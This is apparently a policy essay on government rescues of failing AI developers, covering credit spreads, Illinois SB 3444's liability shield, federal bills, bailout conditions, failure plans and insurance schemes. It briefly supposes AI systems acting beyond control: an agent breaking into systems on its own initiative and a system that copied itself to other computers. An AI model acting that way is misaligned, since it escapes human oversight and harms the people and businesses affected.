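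Furman worries more about smaller forms of support. If the government buys shares in a company or helps it financially, investors may assume that the government would also rescue the company in a crisis. By that reasoning, the government's stake in Intel could make a promise not to rescue AI companies less believable, even though Intel is a chipmaker.

### What debt prices reveal

The price of AI companies' debt might show whether lenders expect a rescue. One useful measure is the spread on a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. The spread is the yearly cost of this protection in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. In October 2026, Reuters reported a record spread of 288 basis points for Oracle, and a spread of 424 for SoftBank, a large investor in AI. CoreWeave's spread had passed 1,000.

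The formula used earlier for banks converts these spreads into a chance of default, given an assumed chance of rescue. The table assumes that lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default without a rescue.

| Company | Spread | Yearly chance of default if lenders expect no rescue | Yearly chance of default if they see a 50% chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 288 basis points | 4.8% | 9.6% |
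| SoftBank | 424 basis points | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| CoreWeave | 1,000 basis points | 16.7% | 33.3% |

These percentages are probably too high, because sellers of protection also charge for uncertainty. More importantly, the spread alone can't show which column is right. Lenders might think Oracle fairly safe and expect no help, or think it twice as risky and expect a rescue half the time. The spreads clearly rule out only the belief that a rescue is almost certain, since lenders would then charge very little for the risk of default.

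Oracle's spread rose from below 60 basis points in November 2025, about when the White House ruled out a bailout, to around 300 a year later, according to Dubitsky. Lenders may have stopped expecting a rescue, but Oracle's heavy spending and weaker credit rating could explain the rise on their own.

Lenders have also responded strongly to CoreWeave's risks, as they do when they expect to bear at least some of the losses. They were becoming more relaxed in June 2026, when the data-centre builder Applied Digital borrowed at 7% for a site that CoreWeave would use, down from 10% the previous November, according to Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*. But by mid-October, the yield on bonds that CoreWeave had sold in June had risen from 9.675% to about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).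 In November, CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured borrowing for now, even though its revenue had grown by 168%, as Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*.

A promise from a strong private company can greatly reduce borrowing costs. In early December, CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion against chips that it uses to serve Meta, at three percentage points above a benchmark rate. Investors offered more than twice as much as it needed (金融界, *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价*, 2026). While banks were preparing the loan, *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) put the cost at about 7%, less than half the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in October. The chips also make the loan safer, so the gap doesn't measure the value of Meta's contract alone.

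SpaceX would have an unusually good claim to a rescue on security grounds, because it owns the AI developer xAI and launches satellites for the US military. Yet Scott (2026) reports in *Credit Markets Brand Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) And SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCX) As Junk* that traders were pricing its debt as junk in late November, despite its higher official rating. Either lenders doubted that the government would step in, or they expected to lose money even if it did.

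A researcher could isolate the effect of an expected rescue by testing whether lenders respond less to risk at the largest AI companies than at smaller ones, as Acharya and colleagues did with banks. This test would be difficult to apply to the developers themselves. OpenAI has little publicly traded debt, and Alphabet's swap spread, though also at a record in October, was far below Oracle's. Most of the available prices come from the developers' suppliers and investors, which a government might rescue for different reasons.

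### Failure after an accident

A developer might instead fail because one of its systems caused a disaster. The government would then have to deal with the victims as well as the lenders, and the public would probably have much less sympathy for the company.

Trout sets out two conditions for charity hazard in the AI industry. An accident must be large enough to trigger an emergency government response, and officials must think the industry important enough to prop up afterwards. Trout considers the first condition met as long as experts can't rule out catastrophes such as AI agents disabling critical infrastructure or criminals using AI to build biological weapons. The second seems increasingly likely as governments come to see AI as vital to security and growth.

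The second condition matters more for bailouts, cheap loans and generous contracts than for emergency services, which a government would provide even if it were willing to let the developer go bankrupt. The charity hazard from emergency services therefore doesn't depend on the developer being too big to fail.

Free government help in containing an accident may have a modest effect on safety. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost public agencies $5 billion to contain. If the developer expected to repay the agencies, a precaution that halved the chance would save it an extra $25 million a year on average. If it expected free help, it would ignore that $25 million. Free help wouldn't change the incentives of a developer whose assets would all go to the victims anyway, because it couldn't have repaid the agencies.

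Trout found limited free relief after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, which suggests that a government can respond to a disaster without excusing those responsible from paying. But US law already required oil companies to pay for cleaning up their spills, and BP, the main company involved, could afford it. Congress has passed no similar law for AI accidents, and a developer that had just lost its customers might have little money left.

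Trout also argues that a public backlash would make charity hazard less likely, because politicians would find it hard to bail out the industry if a disaster had led voters to demand strict new rules. Trout says the two outcomes exclude each other only "to an extent", and the financial crisis led to both. Congress funded the bank rescue in 2008 and passed the Dodd-Frank Act less than two years later.

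A backlash could even create pressure for wider support. New restrictions on similar systems would reduce the value of the failed developer's models and cut its rivals' revenue, leaving fewer companies able to take over its business. The government might also need the developer's engineers to find and shut down a system that had copied itself to other computers. It could pay their wages until they finished and still let the shareholders lose everything.

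## Laws that would cap or shield AI developers' liability

Liability law and any government rescue would both affect how much a developer pays after a disaster. In 2026, Illinois legislators considered a bill that would have freed developers from paying for some of the worst accidents. Members of Congress have proposed narrower protections and new grounds for suing developers.

### What developers owe now

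US developers mostly face the same liability rules as other businesses. To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In a product liability case, the victim argues that the product was defective, for example because its design was unsafe or it lacked a necessary warning. Courts haven't resolved whether AI software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against Character.ai go ahead, but the company later settled.

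Both kinds of case can be hard to prove. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* points out that AI systems are opaque and that several companies may have helped build and run one, so victims struggle to show whose mistake hurt them. The European Union has revised its product liability rules partly for this reason, though it never adopted a separate directive on AI liability.

Several pending cases will test these rules. By June 2026, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over a teenager's fatal overdose and another from the state of Florida, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that the family of a school shooting victim has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT told the attacker how to use a firearm and when to strike. The shooting case is closer to the catastrophes that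 worry legislators because it concerns harm to someone other than the user.

### How far insurance and assets would stretch

Trout describes three kinds of business insurance that might pay such claims. One covers professional mistakes, such as a bug in code that an AI agent wrote. Another covers injuries and physical damage, such as those caused by a machine that a model controls. Some cyber policies might also pay if an agent made a data breach worse. Few of these policies mention AI, but courts usually interpret ambiguous wording in the customer's favour.

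Insurance limits are low compared with the losses from a catastrophe. If a policy pays at most $5 million per claim, it still pays only $5 million for a single data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits. The largest policies Trout found were in the low billions, and a company that combined several could get at most $20 billion in coverage. Trout and colleagues expect losses in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay.

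Developers' finances have changed much more than the insurance market. When Trout asked in 2025 whether developers could pay $20 billion, that sum was a third of Anthropic's $60 billion valuation and about 7% of OpenAI's $300 billion valuation. It was roughly 1% of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading and 2% of OpenAI's value in August 2026. Anthropic's share sale alone raised about four times the $20 billion.

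So neither company is likely to be judgment-proof for a $20 billion accident, although a valuation overstates what victims could collect because the share price would fall after a disaster. A catastrophe costing hundreds of billions could still ruin either company, and a start-up worth a few billion dollars couldn't cover even the $20 billion accident.

The richest AI developers now have a weaker case for special protection from liability. A law that capped liability at $1 billion would excuse them from damages they could pay and partly insure against.

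### What Illinois SB 3444 would have done

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have limited the liability of anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. The bill would have protected only developers, so a bank or hospital that used the model could still have been liable.

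**Critical harms.** The shield applied to "critical harms", which meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, described it as covering any disaster of that size, but the bill was narrower. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

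- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- through conduct of its own, with "no meaningful human intervention", that would be a crime if a person did it.

The shield could have applied if a model helped terrorists make a pathogen that injured 100 people, or if an AI agent broke into companies' systems on its own initiative and destroyed $1 billion of property. The ordinary liability rules would probably have applied if doctors followed a chatbot's bad advice and 100 patients died. A court might have struggled to decide whether the shield applied when a model helped human hackers, because the crimes on the list included aiding someone else's crime.

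The threshold also meant that a negligent developer could have owed $999 million for a disaster just below it and nothing for one just above it. In court, the developer would have had a reason to argue that the damage was larger than the victims claimed. While an accident was still unfolding, the developer's liability could have fallen as the damage grew past the threshold.

A developer would have lost the bill's protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so the bill would have excused developers that were merely careless. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a defendant's state of mind usually doesn't matter in cases about highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove.

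**The required documents.** To qualify, a developer had to publish two documents. One was a safety protocol describing:

- its tests and the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous;
- its precautions, and how it judged whether they worked;
- whether and how it used outside assessors;
- its security for unreleased model weights;
- how it would monitor a model after release and respond to harm;
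- how it decided that a model needed a new assessment.

The other was a report, published when the model came out, that summarised the test results and the steps taken in response. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details from both.

The bill set no minimum standard for any of these precautions. A developer could comply by stating that it used no outside assessors. The shield required it to follow its protocol before releasing the model, but not afterwards, when most of the harm would presumably occur. The developer also didn't need new documents for a model that it reasonably expected to be no more dangerous than one it had already evaluated.

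**Other ways to qualify.** A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree to follow the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, or give a US federal agency access to its models for testing, though the models did not have to pass. Some leading developers had already done one or both, according to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), so the bill might have required little new from them.

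Finally, the whole act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

### How the shield differed from the nuclear cap

The Price-Anderson Act caps what nuclear operators pay but requires them to carry insurance and to share the cost of a larger accident after it happens. SB 3444 required neither. The table compares what victims could collect from a developer that was negligent but not reckless, had published its documents and had enough money to pay. It assumes the harm arose in one of the two ways the bill covered.

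| Damage | Under ordinary negligence law | Under SB 3444 | Under a copy of the nuclear system |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing | $5 billion |
| $40 billion | $40 billion | Nothing | About $16.3 billion |

The first row assumes that fewer than 100 people died or were seriously injured. The last column assumes that AI developers could raise as much as the owners of 95 reactors, which is doubtful. Even a much smaller pool would have given victims more than SB 3444 did.

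### OpenAI's support and its reversal

OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, and the bill's sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer. In April 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's relations with state governments, told Munis that transparency laws shouldn't provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic instead backed a bill that would require public safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for some injuries to children.

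Gabriel Weil, the law professor who has proposed punitive damages for near-catastrophes, called OpenAI's position "pretty indefensible". He thought developers would have received almost total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. Weil already favored increasing developers' liability and has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to do so. But Lior reached a similar view, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

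OpenAI changed course in May, when OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that the company had testified for the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to AI safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement.

That explanation is hard to accept, because the shield was the core of SB 3444. Developers had to publish the protocol and the report only as conditions for receiving the shield, so removing it would have removed the bill's transparency requirements too. OpenAI may still have cared more about aligning state and federal rules than about immunity.

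The Senate extended the bill's deadline four times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The legislative record shows no vote on the bill. Senators could still revive it before the current legislature ends in January 2027, but it has lost its most important supporter.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which became law in July. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the law will require annual outside audits from 2028. Only state officials can enforce the law, but a victim can still sue for negligence, and a developer's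 failure to follow its own published framework might be useful evidence.

### Federal proposals

According to the California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, the policy analyst Dean Ball has said that the easiest demand for the industry to unite behind is a federal "liability standard" that would shield developers from most legal liability. Federal proposals so far have been more varied.

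The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would limit developers' liability for mistakes that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI tools in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents explaining how its model works and how it is meant to behave, and reckless developers would get no protection. The reasoning is that a trained professional can check the tool's output and remains responsible to the client. This reasoning makes more sense for a lawyer reviewing a contract than for an agent acting without supervision, which SB 3444 would have covered.

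Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have government-licensed auditors assess how the largest developers manage catastrophic risks. If a model they had assessed later caused a catastrophe, victims generally couldn't sue the auditors.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. A business that lost its factory couldn't sue the auditor. An auditor that followed the law and the government's guidance wouldn't be liable even if it missed an obvious danger.

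This clause gives developers no immunity, but it creates its own moral hazard, since an auditor that can't be sued has less reason to be thorough. However, audit firms would probably be too small to pay for a catastrophe, and might refuse the work without protection. The bill partly replaces the threat of lawsuits with the threat of losing a licence. The government would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

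OpenAI's blueprint, published in June 2026, recommends that liability rules keep companies accountable for severe harms and provide no "blanket safe harbors". The word "blanket" leaves room for a narrower shield. A supporter of SB 3444 could have argued that the bill wasn't a blanket safe harbour because it had conditions and exceptions.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) calls OpenAI's recommendation "a stance rather than a standard". To have any effect, a law would need to specify how careful a developer must be, who can sue, and whether following the safety rules protects a developer completely or only counts as evidence of care. Khan notes that liability matters more under OpenAI's plan because the government would test models before release but couldn't block them.

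The blueprint also asks Congress to override state laws that regulate the same frontier safety risks. Depending on its wording, such a law could protect developers from lawsuits even if it never mentioned immunity. In 2008, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that a federal law overriding state "requirements" for approved medical devices also blocked many injured patients' lawsuits. Congress could avoid this by stating that victims keep their right to sue. Khan also warns that state safety laws could disappear before the federal tests that should replace them are ready.

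Other proposals would add liability. A Senate discussion draft from Marsha Blackburn would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers, which would largely settle the argument over whether AI software is a product.

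The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), introduced one day after the shield bill, SB 3444, takes a similar approach. It sets out claims for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken warranties. A business that substantially changed an AI product would be liable as if it were the developer.

### What a shield buys and what it costs

Legislators can offer developers immunity in exchange for disclosing information about their models, which developers know far better than regulators do. But legislators evidently don't need to offer immunity to get safety frameworks and audits. California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks before SB 3444 appeared. Illinois then required audits as well, with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic and without giving them a shield. Legislators might still have to offer something in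 return for more intrusive demands.

Legal certainty is a better argument for a cap. Nobody knows how a court would handle an AI catastrophe, and fear of an unlimited verdict could keep developers from releasing a useful model. Insurers also find it easier to cover a loss with a known maximum. Trout argues for capping liability and placing it on the developer alone, partly for this reason and partly because AI may bring wide benefits that justify keeping premiums affordable.

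However, these reasons support a cap combined with insurance, not a shield that leaves victims with nothing. SB 3444 also wouldn't have provided much certainty, because the parties could still have disputed whether the developer was reckless, whether the damage reached $1 billion and whether a human had meaningfully intervened. Victims elsewhere might also have been able to sue under another state's law.

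Another defence of the shield is that a developer shouldn't pay for a terrorist's crime. This has some force, and Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will struggle to control or price criminal misuse and that insurance can't replace law enforcement. But ordinary law already lets a developer argue that the criminal's decision, rather than its own carelessness, caused the harm. The defence is much weaker when an AI agent acts on its own, because there may be no criminal to deter. In that case, only the developer and the business running the agent could have prevented the harm, and SB 3444 would have protected the developer.

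A shield would do little damage if liability hardly affected developers' decisions. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. But this thought experiment concerns companies that might be unable to pay, so it doesn't show that a company with plenty of money would be just as careful if the law guaranteed that it would never have to pay.

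Liability matters most for harms that customers don't punish, such as rare catastrophes. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout concludes that companies are neglecting catastrophic risks in particular, but researchers' opinions are only indirect evidence of what companies do.

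SB 3444 would have kept developers liable for smaller accidents, which customers also punish, but not for some of the largest. The $1 billion cap in the earlier example left the developer with a small financial reason to buy the $300 million precaution. The bill's shield would have left no such reason to prevent the accidents it covered, if the developer had published its documents and wasn't reckless.

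The exception for recklessness could also discourage developers from testing for serious problems. If a difficult test reveals one, the developer must fix it or risk being found reckless, but a developer that never runs the test can say it didn't know. A court might treat deliberate ignorance as reckless. The developer also had to describe its tests in its published protocol, but it could choose which tests to include.

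Victims who couldn't sue the developer would probably ask the government for help. Federal law gives the makers of pandemic vaccines broad immunity but also sets up a public fund for people who suffer serious injuries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* questions whether governments should underwrite private technology in this way when, unlike vaccination, it doesn't clearly provide a public good. SB 3444 provided no compensation fund, so politicians would have had to decide after a disaster whether taxpayers or the victims would bear the loss.

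## Which conditions on emergency support could limit risk-taking

A government that bails out a failed developer, or pays for the damage its systems caused, can attach conditions to its support. How much a condition discourages recklessness depends on who loses from it and on whether it affects financial risk or safety risk. Many conditions change behaviour only if owners, lenders and managers expect them before the crisis.

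| Condition | Who loses | Risk it mainly curbs | Must people expect it in advance? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High interest rate | Owners | Financial | Yes | It ruins a weak company, or officials cut it |
| Public shares or warrants | Owners | Both | Yes | The state starts to want fast growth |
| Wiping out shareholders | Owners | Both | Yes | Owners close to ruin gamble to avoid it |
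| Losses for lenders | Lenders | Financial | Yes | Lenders desert other developers too |
| Replacing managers | Managers | Both | Yes | Key engineers leave with them |
| Limits on pay and dividends | Staff and owners | Financial | No | Staff move to rivals |
| Audits and evaluator access | The developer | Safety | No, but it helps | Nobody has to act on the findings |
| Limits on training or release | Owners | Safety | No, but it helps | Officials waive them to get repaid |
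| Incident disclosure | The developer | Safety | Yes | A struggling company hides its accidents |

### Making owners, lenders and managers pay

A high interest rate on emergency loans does the least for safety, since a developer can avoid it by holding more cash. The owners lose much more if the government takes shares. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion after a rescue, and the government receives new shares amounting to 80% of the company. The old owners' remaining 20% is worth $10 billion. Owners who expected this would have a reason to avoid both financial failure and accidents.

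But the government now owns $40 billion of the company's shares. If a regulator delayed a new model for safety reasons and this cut the company's value by 10%, the government's shares would lose $4 billion. That loss would appear in the government's accounts, while any accident the delay prevented would go unseen. The stake would also give officials a reason to rescue the company again. The US government already has a milder version of this conflict. Data & Society (2026) describes it acquiring stakes in AI suppliers while reducing the risk of building data centres and opening new markets for the industry.

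Warrants can make the conflict worse. They gain value if the share price rises far enough, but the holder doesn't have to use them if it falls. The state would therefore profit from a gamble that succeeds without losing as much from one that fails, much like shareholders in a heavily indebted company. A government could reduce these problems by giving its shares to a body with no say over safety rules and committing to sell them by a fixed date. It could also give up its votes, which would keep politicians out of product decisions but leave the state unable to stop reckless managers.

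A rule that wipes out shareholders in a rescue gives them the strongest reason to be careful while the company is healthy, but it can encourage them to take risks once the company is nearly ruined. Suppose the owners' shares are worth $1 billion, and they can make a bet with a 10% chance of gaining $20 billion and a 90% chance of losing $15 billion. The bet loses $11.5 billion on average, but the owners gain $1.1 billion on average because they can't lose more than their $1 billion. The rule therefore works best if a regulator can step in before the company loses all its value.

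Lenders can restrain a developer earlier, by charging more when its plans look risky. They have little reason to do so if they expect full repayment. Suppose a law or their contracts ensured that they would lose at least 20% of their money in any rescue. If a developer with $50 billion of debt adopted a plan that raised its yearly chance of failure from 10% to 15%, its lenders would need another

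5% × 20% × $50 billion = $500 million a year.

To limit risk-taking, a condition that lenders bear losses in a rescue has to be in place when they lend. A developer could, for example, issue bonds that automatically convert into shares if it takes public money. Imposing those losses might lead lenders to other developers to refuse to renew their loans, and a government facing a wider panic could drop the condition.

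Making lenders bear losses does less to improve safety, partly because lenders with collateral are usually paid before accident victims. If victims were paid first, a lender would have more reason to ask how carefully the developer tests its models.

Requiring a company to replace its managers matters most when its founders care more about control than money. Unlike a fine, this condition also affects people who believe they are too important to remove. But a dismissed founder could start another company, and the best engineers could follow them.

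A ban on dividends would not affect most young AI developers because they reinvest their cash. To have an effect, it would need to cover purchases of employees' shares, such as those OpenAI made in August 2026. Limits on pay are riskier because they could drive away the security and safety staff whom the government most wants to keep, so they should probably apply only to senior executives.

### Safety conditions and the problem of timing

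Even owners who expect to lose everything may skip a worthwhile precaution if their company is judgment-proof. Safety conditions act on the precaution directly.

Outside auditors check whether a developer follows its safety procedures, while evaluators test what its models can do. A rescue agreement could give both groups access to unreleased models and internal incident records. The government should choose the auditor, since a firm that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The government would also need the power to act on the results, because publishing a report about a dangerous model does little if the developer can release the model anyway.

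Limits on training or release would stop a developer from spending public money on a more dangerous model. A limit on training has to cover all of the company's training, whoever pays for it. Restricting the loan to wages and existing services isn't enough, because if the government covers $5 billion of wages, the company can move $5 billion of its own money from wages to training.

Limiting a developer's release of new models conflicts with the government's interest as a lender, because the developer may lose customers to rivals and then fail to repay. Officials who want the money back would be tempted to allow the release. This is a reason to give the decision to a safety regulator with no responsibility for the loan.

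Incident disclosure would help other companies as well as the government. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, similar to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rules for cyberattacks. They also propose a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. A developer seeking a rescue has an unusually strong reason to hide an accident, because the news could drive away its remaining customers. A disclosure rule should therefore apply to every large developer long before any needs help.

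Safety conditions should also last for a fixed period, such as three years, rather than until the company repays. In 2009, some banks rushed to repay their government support to escape limits on pay, and a recovering AI company could quickly end safety conditions tied to its debt in the same way.

Terms that officials write during a crisis come too late to affect the decisions that caused it, such as signing leases, borrowing money and skipping tests. An audit required at that point might still find the next danger. The government also has less bargaining power during a crisis, because it may need the company's staff and may have only a weekend to reach an agreement.

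Owners' decisions about risk depend on the treatment they expect at the time. In the earlier example, a $300 million precaution was worth about $240 million a year to owners who expected to lose roughly 80% of a $60 billion company after an accident. If they thought there was an even chance that officials would drop the condition, the precaution would be worth only about $120 million a year. Harsh terms in one rescue can still influence companies that expect to need the next one, provided the government doesn't soften those terms afterwards.

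In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026), who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research centre, wants Congress to debate its response to an AI crash now. Congress put the Dodd-Frank Act together quickly after the 2008 crisis, which left little time to debate larger reforms. Ramzanali opposes a bailout but says that if the government gives companies any relief, the public should get something of equal value, such as shares.

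### Planning for a developer's failure

A failure plan sets out how a company could go bankrupt without endangering its customers or the public. Large US banks have had to write such plans, often called living wills, since the Dodd-Frank Act. A plan for an AI developer would need to protect at least the following:

- **Essential services.** The developer would list the hospitals, utilities and public agencies that depend on its models, and arrange in advance for enough computing power to keep serving them while they switch to another supplier.
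- **Security staff.** A separate fund would pay the people who guard the company's systems and watch for misuse, with a bonus for those who stayed until the end.
- **Model weights.** The plan would record where every copy is and who holds the keys. It would name acceptable types of buyer and say what happens if none appears, such as government custody or deletion.

Suppose the plan needs 500 people at $1 million a year each and $500 million of computing power a month. Six months would cost $250 million for staff and $3 billion for computing. While it was financially healthy, the developer could set aside this $3.25 billion in an account that its lenders couldn't seize. If the account ran short, the government could lend the rest and require repayment from the sale of the company before other lenders received anything. The shareholders would lose everything, and the other lenders would bear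 any remaining losses.

A credible failure plan mainly helps by making it cheaper for the government to refuse a rescue. In the earlier flood-plain argument, the government repaid lenders $8 billion because a default would have done $20 billion of damage. If a failure plan cut that damage to $5 billion, refusing would cost less than the rescue. Lenders would know that the government no longer needed unusual courage to keep its word.

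Wind-down plans can fail if companies treat them as paperwork. In 2016, US regulators rejected the plans of five large banks as not credible. An AI developer's plan would go out of date with each new model, so a regulator would have to rehearse it, for example by moving a real service to another supplier for a day. A plan for one company could also fail in an industry-wide crash, when its rivals had no money to buy the business and every developer's staff were looking for work.

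Finding a buyer would be hard even without a crash. Scherer thinks regulators should stop the largest technology companies from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or smaller cloud companies at distressed prices, because that would leave fewer competitors. Security concerns could also rule out many foreign buyers. Ramzanali proposes that the government turn unwanted data centres into a state-run public cloud. That would deal with the buildings and chips, but the state would still have to decide whether it wanted the failed company's models.

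### Compulsory insurance through a mutual

A failure plan protects the public from a developer's bankruptcy but doesn't compensate people the developer's models have already hurt. Insurance could compensate them, and an insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer before an accident. Whether this works depends heavily on the details, and Trout contrasts two ways of making insurance compulsory.

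The worse version of the insurance covers many businesses for all kinds of harm, but only up to about $100 million each. Insurers may exclude catastrophes, and large developers may buy the policy from a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive adds almost nothing, because the parent company is in effect monitoring itself and paying its own claims.

The better version of the insurance requirement would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to specified catastrophes. These developers would have to buy at least about $2 billion of cover, without the usual exclusions for biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a strong financial rating and couldn't be a captive (a subsidiary that insures its parent company). Trout expects the developers to end up with one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned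 by its customers).

The members of a mutual insurer pay for each other's carelessness, so they have a reason to watch each other and to share safety research. They can also vote on its board. Trout notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. Some public funds, at the other extreme, charge everyone the same rate. The US fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful oil company pays as much per barrel as a careless one.

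The cost of cover probably wouldn't change a rich developer's behaviour by itself. Suppose the $300 million precaution halves a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would use up the whole $2 billion policy. It would reduce expected claims by only

0.5% × $2 billion = $10 million a year.

If the members of a mutual considered only claims, they would have no reason to insist on this precaution. They might insist if an accident would also turn the public and regulators against the whole industry. If the accident would cost the other members $60 billion in lost business, preventing it would be worth another $300 million a year to them. Trout considers shared reputation a strong reason for AI developers to police each other. However, some members might expect to gain the careless company's customers instead.

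Pricing would also be difficult. Trout reviewed how insurers had handled cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and found that they did fairly well when they knew a danger existed but were unsure how large it was. They did badly when they hadn't thought of the danger at all, as with terrorism before September 2001. Past claims would be a poor guide for AI because it changes quickly, so Trout and colleagues suggest basing prices partly on tests of how AI systems perform. Insurers forced to cover a catastrophe might still charge more than 10% of the policy's limit each year, or over $200 million for $2 billion of cover. The largest developers could afford that, but a new competitor might not.

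In negligence cases, courts often compare a company's precautions with normal practice in its industry. A single insurer could therefore reduce its claims by keeping normal practice lax. Trout recommends strict liability, which would remove this incentive.

### Shared residual liability

Two billion dollars of insurance would cover only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company can't. The proposal is based on the state guaranty funds for insurers. A formula would set each developer's share according to its level of risk, using factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

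Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and other companies would have to pay the $80 billion it couldn't cover. A $300 million precaution that halves the chance of harm would save the developer an average of only $100 million a year, but it would save the other companies $400 million. They could gain by paying for the precaution themselves, or by refusing to do business with the developer until it paid.

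Friedman hopes this would lead developers to agree on safety standards, share research and accept audits. The law could exempt such agreements from antitrust rules. The companies might also set up a mutual insurer voluntarily, as many of the largest US law firms have done.

Because the other developers pay only after the responsible company has used up its own money, that company's owners would be no less careful than they are under ordinary liability law. But Friedman thinks it may sometimes be better to collect from the other developers sooner. The failing company might be close to an important safety discovery, or its staff and technology might pass to a less scrupulous company or a foreign rival. If the other developers paid early, their money could be a loan to the company, and the company could lose access to government grants.

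An exception for developers close to a safety breakthrough would bring back some of the moral hazard. Every developer would claim to qualify, and an official would have to judge the claim during an emergency. A failure plan seems better, because it could keep the researchers and models together under new owners without rescuing the previous owners.

The formula also bases each developer's share on computing power and revenue, which reflect its size more than how careful it is. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share if neither changed, although it would still benefit from being less likely to cause an accident. A better formula would include the results of outside safety tests.

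The industry could probably share a loss like the estimated $125 billion of damage from Hurricane Katrina, but it would struggle to pay for one like the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion by the estimate Friedman cites. Friedman accepts that the proposal also needs effective liability law, because the other developers pay only if a court first finds one developer liable. Trout, citing the nuclear pool, doubts that charging companies only after an accident is enough to make them organise.

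### Trout's indemnity programme

For harm that no insurer or industry could cover, Trout proposes making the government the insurer and charging developers before anything goes wrong. The programme would work as follows:

1. Every developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join. Size means effective compute, the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
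2. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do.
3. About once a year, it would survey experts on how likely each disaster was for a model of a given size. Most would be independent, but developers would have to take part too.
4. The answers would determine a scale of fees for the year. A developer would pay a fee for each training run, rising with the risk.
5. Some of the money would go back to the industry to pay for safety research.

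If the survey put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000 for a particular training run, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion. A developer that halved the risk would save $500 million if the survey reflected the reduction. Trout argues that this gives developers a clearer signal than an unpredictable court case years later. It would also let them show how dangerous they thought their work was without revealing technical secrets.

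**How the survey rewards honesty.** An agency can't pay experts for being right about a disaster that may never happen. Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

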